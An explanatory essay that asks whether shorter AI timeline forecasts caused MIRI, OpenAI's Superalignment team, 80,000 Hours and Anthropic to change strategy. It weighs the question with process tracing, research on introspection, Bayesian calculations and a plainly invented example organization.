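# Did shorter AI timelines cause alignment organizations to change strategy?

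## Timelines, alignment organizations and the changes in question

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. Since 2017, several organizations that do this work, or that steer people and money toward it, have changed their main activity or priorities and cited the approach of very capable AI as a reason. The relevant ones here are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), OpenAI, 80,000 Hours and Anthropic. The forecasts behind their similar-sounding announcements differ considerably in what they predict and in whether anything about the prediction had recently changed.

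### What a timeline is

Careful forecasters seldom have a single date in mind. They spread their probability over many years and, for convenience, quote the median, the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not. The median can hide part of what they believe, as an invented example shows. Suppose a forecaster divides her probability for some milestone over four periods, then divides it again a month later, after an impressive new model comes out.

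| The milestone arrives | First forecast | Revised forecast |
|---|---|---|
| within 5 years | 10% | 25% |
| in 5 to 10 years | 15% | 15% |
| in 10 to 20 years | 25% | 10% |
| later than that, or never | 50% | 50% |

Her median is 20 years in both columns, but her probability of arrival within five years rose from 10% to 25%, and within ten years from 25% to 40%. Someone who asked only for her median would miss this change, which matters for any project that needs a decade to produce results.

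A median can also fall without any change in the forecast for the next decade. If she had instead moved ten points from the last row of her first forecast into the row above it, her median would have dropped to about 17 years, assuming an even spread within that row.

Real distributions have long tails, which makes the problem worse. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord examines a distribution for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and the middle 80% of the probability ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord complains that most people who hear "four years" will understand "between three and five".

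### AGI and superintelligence

The milestone is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. Neither term has an agreed threshold, so forecasters who use the same word may be predicting the dates of different events.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, conducted in April and May 2026, of AI scientists, economists, industry figures and forecasters with strong records. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median forecast for AGI was 2050. Lee compares this with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State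 of AI Report 2026*, which predicted AGI for 2027 without defining it, so nobody will be able to score the prediction.

Part of that gap comes from who was asked and when. The effect of definitions is clearer when the same forecasters date two milestones. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI progress. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather have its automated researchers and no humans than the best human team in the world and no AI. They gave probabilities between 35% and 65% that AI that beats top experts at virtually every task would arrive before 2028.

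Some writers would drop the term AGI because of this looseness, but Ord would keep it. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can plan for sensibly from the valley even though they may argue about where it began once they are in the mist. That seems right for judging organizations, since a vague forecast can still influence a decision. But each forecast needs its own definition, and a later one may look unchanged only because its definition is more demanding. In a November review of the debate, *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) observed that people who discuss timelines now typically mean the time until some form of superintelligence.

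### The four organizations

MIRI is a small research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that planned to spend $2.1–2.5 million in 2017. Donors fund it, some through matching challenges like the one it ran in December 2017 (MIRI, 2017). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment for that reason, which had nothing to do with timelines (MIRI, 2024). The changes at issue here came later. MIRI started a new research program in 2017, then lost hope in it and turned to policy between 2020 and 2024.

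OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, develops AI models and is funded by investors and paying customers. Alignment is one of its many activities, and this case concerns a single team. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever set that team the goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

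80,000 Hours is a donor-funded nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do good, through articles, a podcast, a job board and individual calls. It does no alignment research, but it influences who goes into the field. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its proactive effort into AGI, after previously covering many causes. It had ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and said that at the most general level this wasn't that big a change. The shift came about a year after a new chief executive took over, following what 80,000 Hours described as a long and unsettled period of interim leadership.

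Anthropic develops the Claude models and competes directly with OpenAI. Investors and customers fund it too, and in September 2026 it was preparing to sell shares to the public (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) the founding idea that a company that builds AI carefully and also succeeds commercially can pull its rivals toward safer practice. The change at issue is Amodei's call for the industry to improve its models more slowly. Two days later, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that heads of competing companies had joined the call. Amodei still opposes a pause. After less than three months, it was hard to tell whether the call amounted to a pivot, meaning a change visible in a company's staff, budget or output.

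### How "short" moved

MIRI's 2017 update and Amodei's 2026 essay both discuss short timelines, but the meaning of "short" changed between them. Helen Toner (2025), a former OpenAI board member, described the shift in a *Rising Tide* essay on how "long" timelines had become startlingly short. Before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, people with short timelines thought that extremely advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years and argued that preparation should start at once. People with long timelines saw no sign that it would arrive in the next 30 years. Toner recalls a 2016 post that took 8,500 words to argue that the probability of advanced AI by 2036 was above 10%.

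Many of the doubters now have timelines of ten to twenty years. Ord's example of a long timeline comes from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median estimate for the full automation of remote work was 2045. At the short end, Amodei thought in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. When MIRI's researchers wrote in the 2024 update that smarter-than-human AI would come "soon", they meant something in between. A staff poll from the autumn of 2023 gave a median of 9 years, and a mean of 14.6 because one person had answered 52.

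The shift toward shorter timelines has not been universal or steady. A reader of Toner's essay objected that timelines had shortened only among people in tech circles, and described a room of computational physicists who laughed at the idea that AI might soon do their jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which does include AI scientists, has a median about 24 years away, longer than even what now counts as a long timeline. Forecasts also moved in both directions during 2025 and 2026. But *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that over 18 months most forecasters, including Todd, had expected too little progress.

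For older cases, "short" means short by the standards of the time. In 2017, MIRI's reference date was 2035, 18 years away. That counted as short then, but someone who predicted 18 years today would be among the skeptics.

### Three claims that announcements run together

An organization that attributes a change in strategy to timelines may mean that timelines are short, that they have become shorter, or that alignment research will not finish in time. People switch between these claims within a paragraph, but each needs different evidence.

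A standing belief that timelines are short can explain why an organization has a certain strategy, but it explains less well why the strategy changed in a particular month. OpenAI's 2023 announcement is close to a pure example of such a belief. Leike and Sutskever wrote that superintelligence seemed far off but could arrive within the decade, and they did not mention having moved from an earlier estimate. Amodei's forecast was already about as short as forecasts get in January 2025, twenty months before he called for a slowdown, so its shortness alone can't explain the timing. His essay bases the call on a recent acceleration and a serious security incident.

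Timelines can become shorter and still be fairly long. In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), the research staff gave moderately more probability to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier, but they still put medium-to-high probability on there being no AGI by then. Their views had changed in roughly the same way as the invented forecaster's.

"Shorter" timelines should mean that the expected date of AGI moved earlier. A forecaster who says 2045 in both 2025 and 2030 has gone from twenty years to fifteen without changing the predicted date. Timelines on the forecasting site Metaculus did shorten by this measure. The average forecast fell from about 50 years to about 5 over a five-year window, and the passage of time accounts for only five of those 45 years. 80,000 Hours wrote that AGI by 2030 was plausible and that this was much sooner than most of its staff would have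 predicted five years before. The statement does not specify when in those five years their view changed.

To say that alignment research will not finish in time is to say that *R*, the number of years the research still needs, is larger than *T*, the number of years until dangerous AI. Timelines can shorten without making the research late. If *T* falls from 20 to 12 and *R* is 10, the research still finishes in time. The research can also become late without any change in forecasts of AI progress, as when a promising approach fails and *R* rises from 15 to 30 while *T* stays at 20.

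In MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the staff attributed their turn to policy to growing pessimism that humanity would solve alignment "in time" and greater hope for international agreements. This explanation doesn't show whether *T* had shrunk or *R* had grown, but there is reason to suspect both. MIRI's leaders had already concluded in 2020 that their main research push had largely failed, which suggests that *R* had grown. In a strategy update published early in 2024, they wrote that they "already had short timelines" when OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made some of them even more pessimistic.

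Amodei makes the same kind of comparison in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) when he asks that risk prevention be given time to keep up. He adds that the extra time must be usable, a condition the two letters leave out. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of that period were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangerous ones.

### The pivots in order

- April 2017: MIRI moves toward new, largely unpublished research directions and closer ties with the leading AI groups.
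- December 2020: MIRI's leaders say that this research has largely failed and begin looking for other plans.
- July 2023: OpenAI starts its Superalignment team, with a four-year goal.
- January 2024: MIRI announces that policy and communications will probably take priority over research, a shift it dates to 2023.
- May 2024: Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, states the new aim, to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.
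- 20 March 2025: Niel Bowerman, the chief executive of 80,000 Hours, announces its focus on AGI.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei calls for a slower pace and commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access.

In each case, somebody held a forecast, somebody made a decision, and the announcement linked the two. The forecast influenced the decision if, without it, the pivot would have come later, been smaller or different, or not happened. Otherwise, the forecast may be a reason that people found afterwards for something they would have done anyway.

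## How to tell a cause from a later justification

Suppose a nonprofit called Alder pays for five-year doctorates in alignment. It then announces that it will replace them with three-month courses because its staff now expect AGI in about 8 years, down from 20. The staff may really have changed their forecast, but that wouldn't show that the new forecast is why Alder dropped the doctorates.

The simplest explanation is that the staff changed the plan because they came to expect AGI sooner and worked out that a student who started now would graduate only three years before it arrived.

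A common cause may instead have changed both the forecast and the plan. For example, an impressive new model might have come out in January, shortening the staff's forecasts and also bringing Alder two thousand applications from programmers who wanted a quick way into the field. Van Evera (1997), in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, gives the example of mittens and snow blowers, whose monthly sales rise and fall together in the northern United States because winter drives both, not because either causes the other.

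Alternatively, the pivot may have had two causes, each enough to end the program on its own. In that case, the staff did worry about the doctorates for the reason they gave, but Alder's largest donor was pulling out of doctoral funding anyway.

Alternatively, someone may have added the forecast after the decision. Perhaps the donor left, the director chose short courses because they are cheap, and the colleague who drafted the announcement gave the forecast as the reason because it sounded right, and she may have believed it.

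These explanations predict different things about Alder's files.

| Explanation | What the dated records should contain |
|---|---|
| The forecast caused the pivot | A shorter forecast before the plan changed; discussion that connects the two; cuts to other slow projects |
| A common cause moved both | An outside event shortly before both changes; arguments for the new plan that would hold on any timeline |
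| The pivot was overdetermined | A shorter forecast and a separate pressure, both under discussion before the decision |
| Someone added the forecast afterwards | A settled plan before the forecast comes up; early drafts that give other reasons; no other decision that fits the new date |

Defining influence by what would have happened without the forecast works poorly when two causes were each enough to produce the decision. If the donor's exit would have ended the doctorates in the same month and in the same way, the forecast made no difference by that definition, even though the staff were sincere and would have acted on it alone. In practice, two causes seldom lead to exactly the same decision. Without the forecast, Alder might have waited another year, or replaced the doctorates with two-year master's degrees. It is usually more useful to ask what the forecast changed about the date,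 size or form of a pivot than whether it was "the" reason.

### Why honest people misreport their reasons

Asking Alder's staff why they did it may not reveal the cause. Some might lie, but the harder problem is that people can be sincerely wrong about their own reasons.

The best-known evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Posing as consumer researchers in a shop, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people favoured the ones further to the right. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, gives the shares from left to right as 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when asked about it directly.

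Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a choice by naming a cause that fits their general ideas about such choices, rather than by identifying the actual cause through introspection. On this theory, people report their reasons correctly when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, and incorrectly when it isn't. At an alignment organization, shorter timelines are a very noticeable and plausible reason to change strategy, so staff would cite them if they had caused the change, and might well cite them even if they hadn't.

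An older experiment by Norman Maier, which Nisbett and Wilson retell, is closer to Alder's situation because it includes a decoy. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart to reach both at once, and asked people to tie them together. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. They then typically tied a weight to a cord within 45 seconds to make a pendulum. Fewer than a third of them mentioned his hint, even under persistent questioning. Some had earlier seen the decoy, in which Maier twirled a weight on a cord, which he had found didn't help people solve the problem. All of them credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

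Memories of past beliefs are also unreliable. In a study by Bem and McConnell, people wrote essays against their own views and shifted toward what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion. Someone at Alder who says "I already had short timelines by then" may be making the same mistake, so a forecast written down at the time is much stronger evidence than a later recollection.

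Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked people to justify choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces, one pair at a time, and asked which face was more attractive. In three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. The total rises to no more than 26% if every later sign of suspicion is counted.

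The explanations for swapped faces were as confident, detailed and emotional as the explanations for real choices. Some participants cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair after they had picked a blond woman. Others described the face they had originally chosen, for instance by praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph now in front of them. So explanations sometimes include part of the true reason, but a fluent and specific explanation doesn't prove that it describes the actual decision.

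### From shoppers to organizations

Psychologists have disputed these results, especially the stocking study. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that the shoppers may have reported their reasons correctly. If they examined the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair that seemed no worse than the last, they would end up choosing the right-most of the identical pairs. They would have been judging quality, and position would have mattered only because it set the order. Newell and Shanks write that, by the original study's standard, someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one is unconsciously influenced by the day of the week. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) likewise argues that skeptics have confused a mental process with its causes. But Sher and Winkielman (2014) think that Newell and Shanks understate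 the evidence for unconscious influence in general. The position effect is also less reliable than its fame suggests. Nakajima and colleagues cite one replication with mixed results, another that found the effect only when shoppers were in a hurry, and several studies in which people preferred the middle.

More recent work has found introspection to be more accurate. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 participants. Each participant made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine features, and then stated how much weight they had given to each feature. The researchers compared these stated weights with those a statistical model inferred from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Participants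 also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen all of those choices. People who have deliberately traded off several considerations seem to know fairly well what they weighed.

That resembles a board meeting more closely than a stocking display does. Still, none of these experiments tested an organization, and their results shouldn't be applied directly to Alder. Its decision took months, and several people with something at stake argued about it. Most importantly, they wrote things down before they knew the outcome. Newell and Shanks ask researchers to record people's reasons during the decision or as soon as possible afterwards, and a memo from before the vote meets that standard as no later interview can.

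An organization's board members may vote for the same plan for different reasons, and the announcement will tend to give the one they can all accept. The person who drafts it may not have attended the meeting. People also write minutes and memos with readers in mind, particularly if they expect the documents to become public.

The dispute over the stockings still shows a useful distinction between what starts a search and what people weigh during it. Alder's director may have begun looking for a new program because a donor left, and then chosen short courses over master's degrees because of the forecast. If she says that timelines decided the matter, she correctly explains why she chose short courses but not why she needed a new program. An investigator who has only her answer will attribute the whole change in strategy to the forecast.

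### Four kinds of evidence

Historians and political scientists face this problem constantly, since they can't rerun a war without one of its causes. For single cases they use process tracing, which *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence, chosen and analyzed in light of the investigator's questions and hypotheses. Evidence is diagnostic if it is more likely under some explanations than others.

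Van Evera grades evidence by two properties of the prediction behind it. The prediction is certain if the explanation must be false without the evidence. It is unique if no other explanation predicts the same evidence. Combining these properties gives four tests.

A straw in the wind is evidence that is neither certain nor unique. In the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", which Collier uses as a running example, a racehorse vanishes from its stable at night and the dog doesn't bark. The dog probably knew the intruder, perhaps the horse's trainer, but its silence doesn't prove this. At Alder, social media posts in which staff worry about short timelines would be straws in the wind, because such posts are also common at organizations that never change their plans.

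A hoop test is certain but not unique, which means an explanation must pass it to survive but gains little support by passing. Van Evera's example is whether a murder suspect was in the state on the day of the murder. If he wasn't, he is innocent, but if he was, that does little to show guilt, because many innocent people were there too. For Alder, the test is whether anyone who took part in the decision held the shorter forecast before making it. If the forecast reached them only after they voted, it did not cause their decision.

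Smoking-gun evidence strongly supports an explanation, but its absence does little to rule the explanation out. If an Alder board paper from April, when money for the doctorates was still secure, argued that new students would graduate too late to be useful, that would be strong evidence that the forecast had influenced the plan. Not finding such a paper would mean little, because many boards record their decisions without their arguments.

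Doubly decisive evidence settles the question either way, as when a bank's camera records the robbers' faces. Organizations rarely leave such evidence. Alder would have left it if its board had resolved a year earlier to renew the doctorates unless the staff's median timeline fell below ten years, and had then followed that rule. If Alder ended the doctorates while the median was fifteen years, something else caused the decision.

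Collier notes that social scientists rarely find a single piece of doubly decisive evidence, but that several weaker tests together can sometimes be as decisive. Holmes rules out two human suspects with hoop tests, then infers from several weaker clues that the horse kicked the trainer to death. This kind of elimination works only when the explanations are mutually exclusive, and explanations of an organization's pivot often aren't. Proving that a donor left doesn't rule out a shorter timeline forecast as another cause. In a 2019 addendum, Collier acknowledged this limit of his original framework and, following the political scientist Sherry Zaks, added rival explanations that can be true together.

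People who agree on the facts can still disagree about which test those facts pass. Van Evera cites a meeting in December 1912 at which Kaiser Wilhelm II and his military leaders talked of war. Some historians treat it as a smoking gun for a German plot. Critics reply that the Kaiser often vented by saying things he didn't mean, so the talk fits other explanations just as well. Similarly, an alarmed memo about timelines is weak evidence that timelines changed an organization's strategy if its author sends one every month.

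The suspicion that an organization invented its reason afterwards becomes hard to test if the lack of an incriminating email counts as evidence for it, just as finding one would. Some historians believe that American leaders conspired to start the war of 1898 to seize the Philippines. When others point out that no diary, private letter or official archive mentions such a plan, the believers answer that good conspirators don't keep records. Anyone who suspects an organization of inventing its reason should be wary of this reply.

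### Five questions to ask of a pivot

Applied to pivots and forecasts, these tests suggest five questions.

The hoop test is whether the decision-makers revised their forecast before they settled on the new strategy. Applying it requires the dates of both events, which announcements seldom give. The date of the announcement can't substitute for either, because months can pass between a decision and its publication. If Alder's staff shortened their forecast in January and the board voted in May, the forecast remains a possible cause, but so do other events that preceded the vote.

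So the investigator should also ask whether anything else happened at the same time, such as a new director arriving, a donor leaving, a research program failing or a new model coming out. Such an event doesn't rule out the forecast as a cause, but the investigator then has to separate the two explanations. Comparing Alder with other funders can help. If they had the same increase in applications and also started short courses, but kept their old forecasts, then Alder would probably have started its courses without changing its forecast.

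The next test is whether the organization moved money and staff. Changes in budgets and hiring are stronger evidence of a pivot than a published sentence about AGI, because they commit resources. But they don't show that the forecast caused the pivot, since losing a donor also changes budgets. Decisions that only the forecast would explain are better evidence of the cause. Collier, drawing on the work of James Mahoney, calls these auxiliary outcomes, meaning effects outside the main story that the same cause should also have produced. If Alder's leaders really expected AGI in eight years, they might spend the reserves faster, or decline to start a ten-year project that had nothing to do with doctorates.

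Forecasts sometimes lengthen again. People who changed a plan because AGI seemed near then have a reason to reconsider it, while those with other reasons for the plan will hardly react. The fair test is whether anyone reconsidered the plan, since requiring a full reversal would be too harsh. Van Evera warns against tests that a true explanation can fail because an opposing force masks its effect, and sunk costs are such a force. Alder, for example, may have let its doctoral supervisors go and signed contracts for the courses. The forecast may also have lengthened only part of the way back, from 8 years to 10, which would leave the case for short courses nearly intact.

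Finally, a statement is weaker evidence if the organization gained from making it. If a short timeline helped Alder raise money or recruit, Alder had a motive to cite one whether or not it had influenced the plan. The statement may still be true, but we would expect to hear it in either case. A forecast deserves more trust if it embarrasses its author or loses the organization a donor, or if staff gave it in private before they had anything to justify.

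These questions are about whether the forecast caused the change, not whether it was a good reason for it. An organization may change its strategy because of a forecast that doesn't logically support the change.

### Adding up the evidence at Alder

The answers will often point in different directions, and Bayes' rule shows how to combine them. In its simplest form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

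The prior odds are how much more probable one explanation seems than another before the evidence comes in. The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the second is true. A ratio above 1 favors the first explanation, a ratio below 1 favors the second, and a ratio of 1 favors neither.

Suppose an investigator gives even odds, 1 to 1, to two explanations of Alder's pivot: the forecast caused it, or someone added the forecast afterwards to justify it. The investigator then learns three things. A January memo contains the staff's shorter forecast and raises the question of what it means for Alder's programs. The largest donor stopped paying for doctorates in March, two months before the board voted. That same spring, Alder abandoned a ten-year textbook project that another donor was still willing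 to fund.

| Evidence | Probability if the forecast caused the pivot | Probability if someone added it afterwards | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The January memo | 60% | 15% | 4 |
| The donor's exit in March | 20% | 60% | 1/3 |
| The end of the textbook project | 30% | 10% | 3 |

The memo raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1. The donor's exit cuts them to 4:3, and the textbook project brings them back to 4:1. Odds of 4:1 mean an 80% probability that the forecast caused the pivot. The order of the evidence doesn't affect the result.

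The table omits the announcement because it would do almost nothing to distinguish the two explanations. Alder would very probably have cited its forecast if the forecast had caused the pivot, and by definition would have cited it if the forecast was a justification added later. Useful evidence is something Alder would have been unlikely to produce under one of the two explanations.

The 80% figure is less certain than it looks, because every number behind it is a judgement. A skeptic might say that alignment organizations circulate memos about timelines all the time, that losing a main donor is just the sort of thing a convenient story would cover up, and that ten-year textbook projects are abandoned for many reasons. Someone more sympathetic could adjust each judgement the other way.

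| | Skeptic | First estimate | Sympathizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio for the memo | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Ratio for the donor's exit | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Ratio for the textbook project | 1.5 | 3 | 5 |
| All three multiplied | 0.5 | 4 | 20 |
| Probability that the forecast caused the pivot, from even odds | 33% | 80% | 95% |
| The same, from prior odds of 1 to 3 | 14% | 57% | 87% |

Every ratio in the outer columns is within a factor of two of the first estimate, but starting from even odds, the final probabilities range from 33% to 95%. With a less favorable prior, the skeptic ends up at 14%. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman 2017) recommends this kind of calculation for case studies but concedes that nobody can specify the probabilities unambiguously. It sees the method's value partly in locating disagreements. The skeptic and the sympathizer differ most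 over the memo, by a factor of four, so they could count how often Alder's staff wrote such memos in earlier years. In *A Seminal Achievement*, Bennett (2022) quotes a colleague's similar defense of the method, that analysts had to make these judgements anyway and the arithmetic makes them explicit.

The choice of explanations matters as much as the ratios. Suppose the investigator also considers overdetermination, in which the forecast and the donor's exit were each enough to end the doctorates. The memo and the end of the textbook project are then as likely as if the forecast had acted alone (60% and 30%), and the donor's exit is as likely as if it had been the only cause (60%). If the three explanations start at one third each, overdetermination comes out at 71%, the forecast alone at 24%, and the forecast as an afterthought at 6%. The forecast alone is still four times as likely as the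 forecast as an afterthought, but the earlier 80% came from leaving out overdetermination, which fits the three facts best.

Multiplying the ratios is also valid only if each piece of evidence is new. Suppose three of Alder's employees tell the investigator that timelines caused the decision. The first interview might justify a ratio of 2, say 90% against 45%. If all three had that ratio, the odds would rise from 4:1 to 32:1, and the probability to 97%.

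But the three attended the same staff meeting in June, where the director explained the decision. Once one of them has repeated the director's account, the others will very likely repeat it too, whether or not it is correct. The weight of the second interview therefore depends on how probable it is given the first. If that probability is 95% under one explanation and 90% under the other, the ratio is only about 1.06, and the same goes for the third interview. Together the three interviews then raise the odds to about 9:1, or 90%. The same reasoning applies to three blog posts that all rely on one announcement.

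One possible cause can also depend on another, which changes how to read the evidence. If the donor left because its own staff had come to expect AGI sooner, its exit is weaker evidence against timelines as the cause of the pivot. In that case a forecast did drive the pivot, but it was the donor's forecast, and Alder only passed it on.

### The organizations nobody looks at

Even a perfect method for judging single cases can mislead if it is applied only to organizations that changed strategy. Suppose 30 of 40 alignment organizations shorten their forecasts in a given year. Six of those 30 change strategy, as do two of the ten whose forecasts stay the same. The rate is 20% in both groups, so a shorter forecast made a change in strategy no more likely. Someone who studies only the eight organizations that changed strategy will find that six of them, or 75%, had first shortened their forecasts.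 If all six mention this in their announcements, the pattern will look like strong evidence that shorter forecasts caused the changes.

A search for announcements that cite timelines misses the 24 organizations that shortened their forecasts but kept the same strategy, because organizations don't announce that their strategy is unchanged. It also misses organizations that changed strategy without mentioning timelines. Some of these may have had no forecast in mind, but others may have acted on one without saying so, perhaps because short timelines would have sounded eccentric to their donors. The search can therefore hide real influence as well as exaggerate it.

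MIRI, OpenAI, 80,000 Hours and Anthropic would all turn up in such a search, and MIRI is easier to study than most because it publishes unusually candid accounts of its own reasoning. A count across these four therefore can't show how often forecasts change strategies in the field. Van Evera objects to "arguing by example" for this reason, but he accepts examples as evidence if they represent the full range of cases or if the investigator describes one in enough detail to make it a case study. Four organizations can't represent the field, but enough detail is available for case studies. A memo written before a vote bears on that vote regardless of how the investigator chose the organization.

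## Did the forecast call for the change?

A forecast is more likely to have caused a pivot if it was also a good reason to pivot. Suppose Alder had told its donors that it would start funding ten-year fellowships because AGI was eight years away. An investigator would look for another cause, because few people who believed that forecast would respond that way. Such a mismatch makes the forecast a less likely cause but doesn't rule it out.

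"AGI may come soon" doesn't recommend anything by itself. To get from there to "we should change what we do", an organization needs further premises:

- Its present work is too slow to pay off before AGI arrives.
- Few people are preparing for an early arrival, so an extra person or dollar achieves more there.
- An early arrival is more dangerous, so there is more risk to reduce.
- The organization can do something useful in the time left, and more useful than its present work.

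Any of these can be false even if the forecast is right. Some work takes effect well before AGI is expected. A reader of the essay *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless* noted that anti-malaria bednets last only about three years. Expecting AGI in eight years is therefore not a reason to stop buying them. The essay itself adds that if AI is disruptive enough to make today's plans obsolete, many plans for AI safety will become obsolete too.

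### Two projects and two timelines

Alder's choice between doctorates and short courses shows how the premises combine. We assume that a doctorate achieves nothing for ten years, because graduates need time to do research that matters. When the staff's median forecast for AGI was 20 years, they put the chance of AGI within ten years at 20%. Now that their median is 8 years, they put it at 60%.

The scores below are invented. They represent how much each program would reduce the risk of an AI takeover with the same funding. Each expected score is the early score times the chance of early AGI, plus the late score times the chance of late AGI.

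| Program | Score if AGI is early | Score if AGI is late | Expected score, old forecast | Expected score, new forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short courses | 6 | 4 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| Doctorates | 0 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Doctorates with twice the late payoff | 0 | 20 | 16 | 8 |

With the ordinary doctorates, the new forecast changes which program is better. The doctorates score 8 and the courses 4.4 under the old forecast, but the doctorates score 4 and the courses 5.2 under the new one. The two programs tie when the chance of early AGI is 50%, so the doctorates would still have been better if that chance had only doubled, from 20% to 40%.

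If the doctorates have twice the late payoff, they are the better choice under both forecasts. Alder's staff could then change their timelines a lot and still have no reason to change their program. If they had believed those scores and still said they ended the doctorates because of the forecast, an investigator should look for other reasons.

In his Forethought essay on broad timelines, Ord gives an example of a slow project that is still worth doing after allowing for the chance that AI arrives first. After publishing *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he thought it was too late to write another. He later concluded that he had given this argument too much weight. A book needs about five years to have its effect, and he saw only a one-in-five chance that transformative AI would arrive sooner, so 80% of the expected value remained. He guesses that when someone's best option takes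 five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after they account for timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the next.

That calculation depends on Ord's forecast, which has a median of 2038. One reader of the essay put the chance of fully automated AI research within five years at 50%. On that forecast, the book would lose about half its value, and a quicker project would be much more likely to beat it.

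### Probability and leverage

The scores in Alder's table are as important as the forecast, but people discuss them much less. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor separate the probability of a scenario from its "leverage", the expected impact of a strategy if that scenario comes true. They compare three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

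People usually argue for concentrating on the earliest scenario because it is neglected and dangerous. MacAskill and Taylor accept both points, but think people overlook that longer timelines would give the field more time to gather money, train researchers and work out what to do. They estimate that the effective altruism community, a movement of people trying to do as much good as they can, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, its resources would be two to six times larger in 2035 than in 2027. But governments and other funders would probably also have taken up the problem by then, leaving fewer great opportunities.

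They also ask how much good it does to prevent a takeover. If humanity avoids one, a small group might still seize power, or people might lock in bad values. Each author estimated the chance of avoiding each of four such failures, given that the earlier ones had been avoided.

| Chance of success, given no AI takeover | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
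| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Enough people in power with good values | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| Those values survive reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| All four multiplied | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

Taylor and MacAskill disagree enormously about how good the future is likely to be, but both think preventing a takeover is worth more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 scenario. Taylor puts it at 1.29 times as much and MacAskill at 1.54 times. Before accounting for how likely each scenario is, someone should prefer to work on the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more there on Taylor's numbers, or 54% more on MacAskill's.

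Alder could apply these ratios by treating early AGI like the 2027 scenario and late AGI like the 2035 one. With Taylor's ratio, the early score for the short courses falls from 6 to about 4.7, and their expected score under the new forecast falls to 4.4. They still beat the ordinary doctorates, which score 4. With MacAskill's ratio, the courses' expected score falls to 3.9, and they narrowly lose to the doctorates. Two directors with identical forecasts could choose different programs because they disagree about what kind of future humanity would have if it avoided a takeover.

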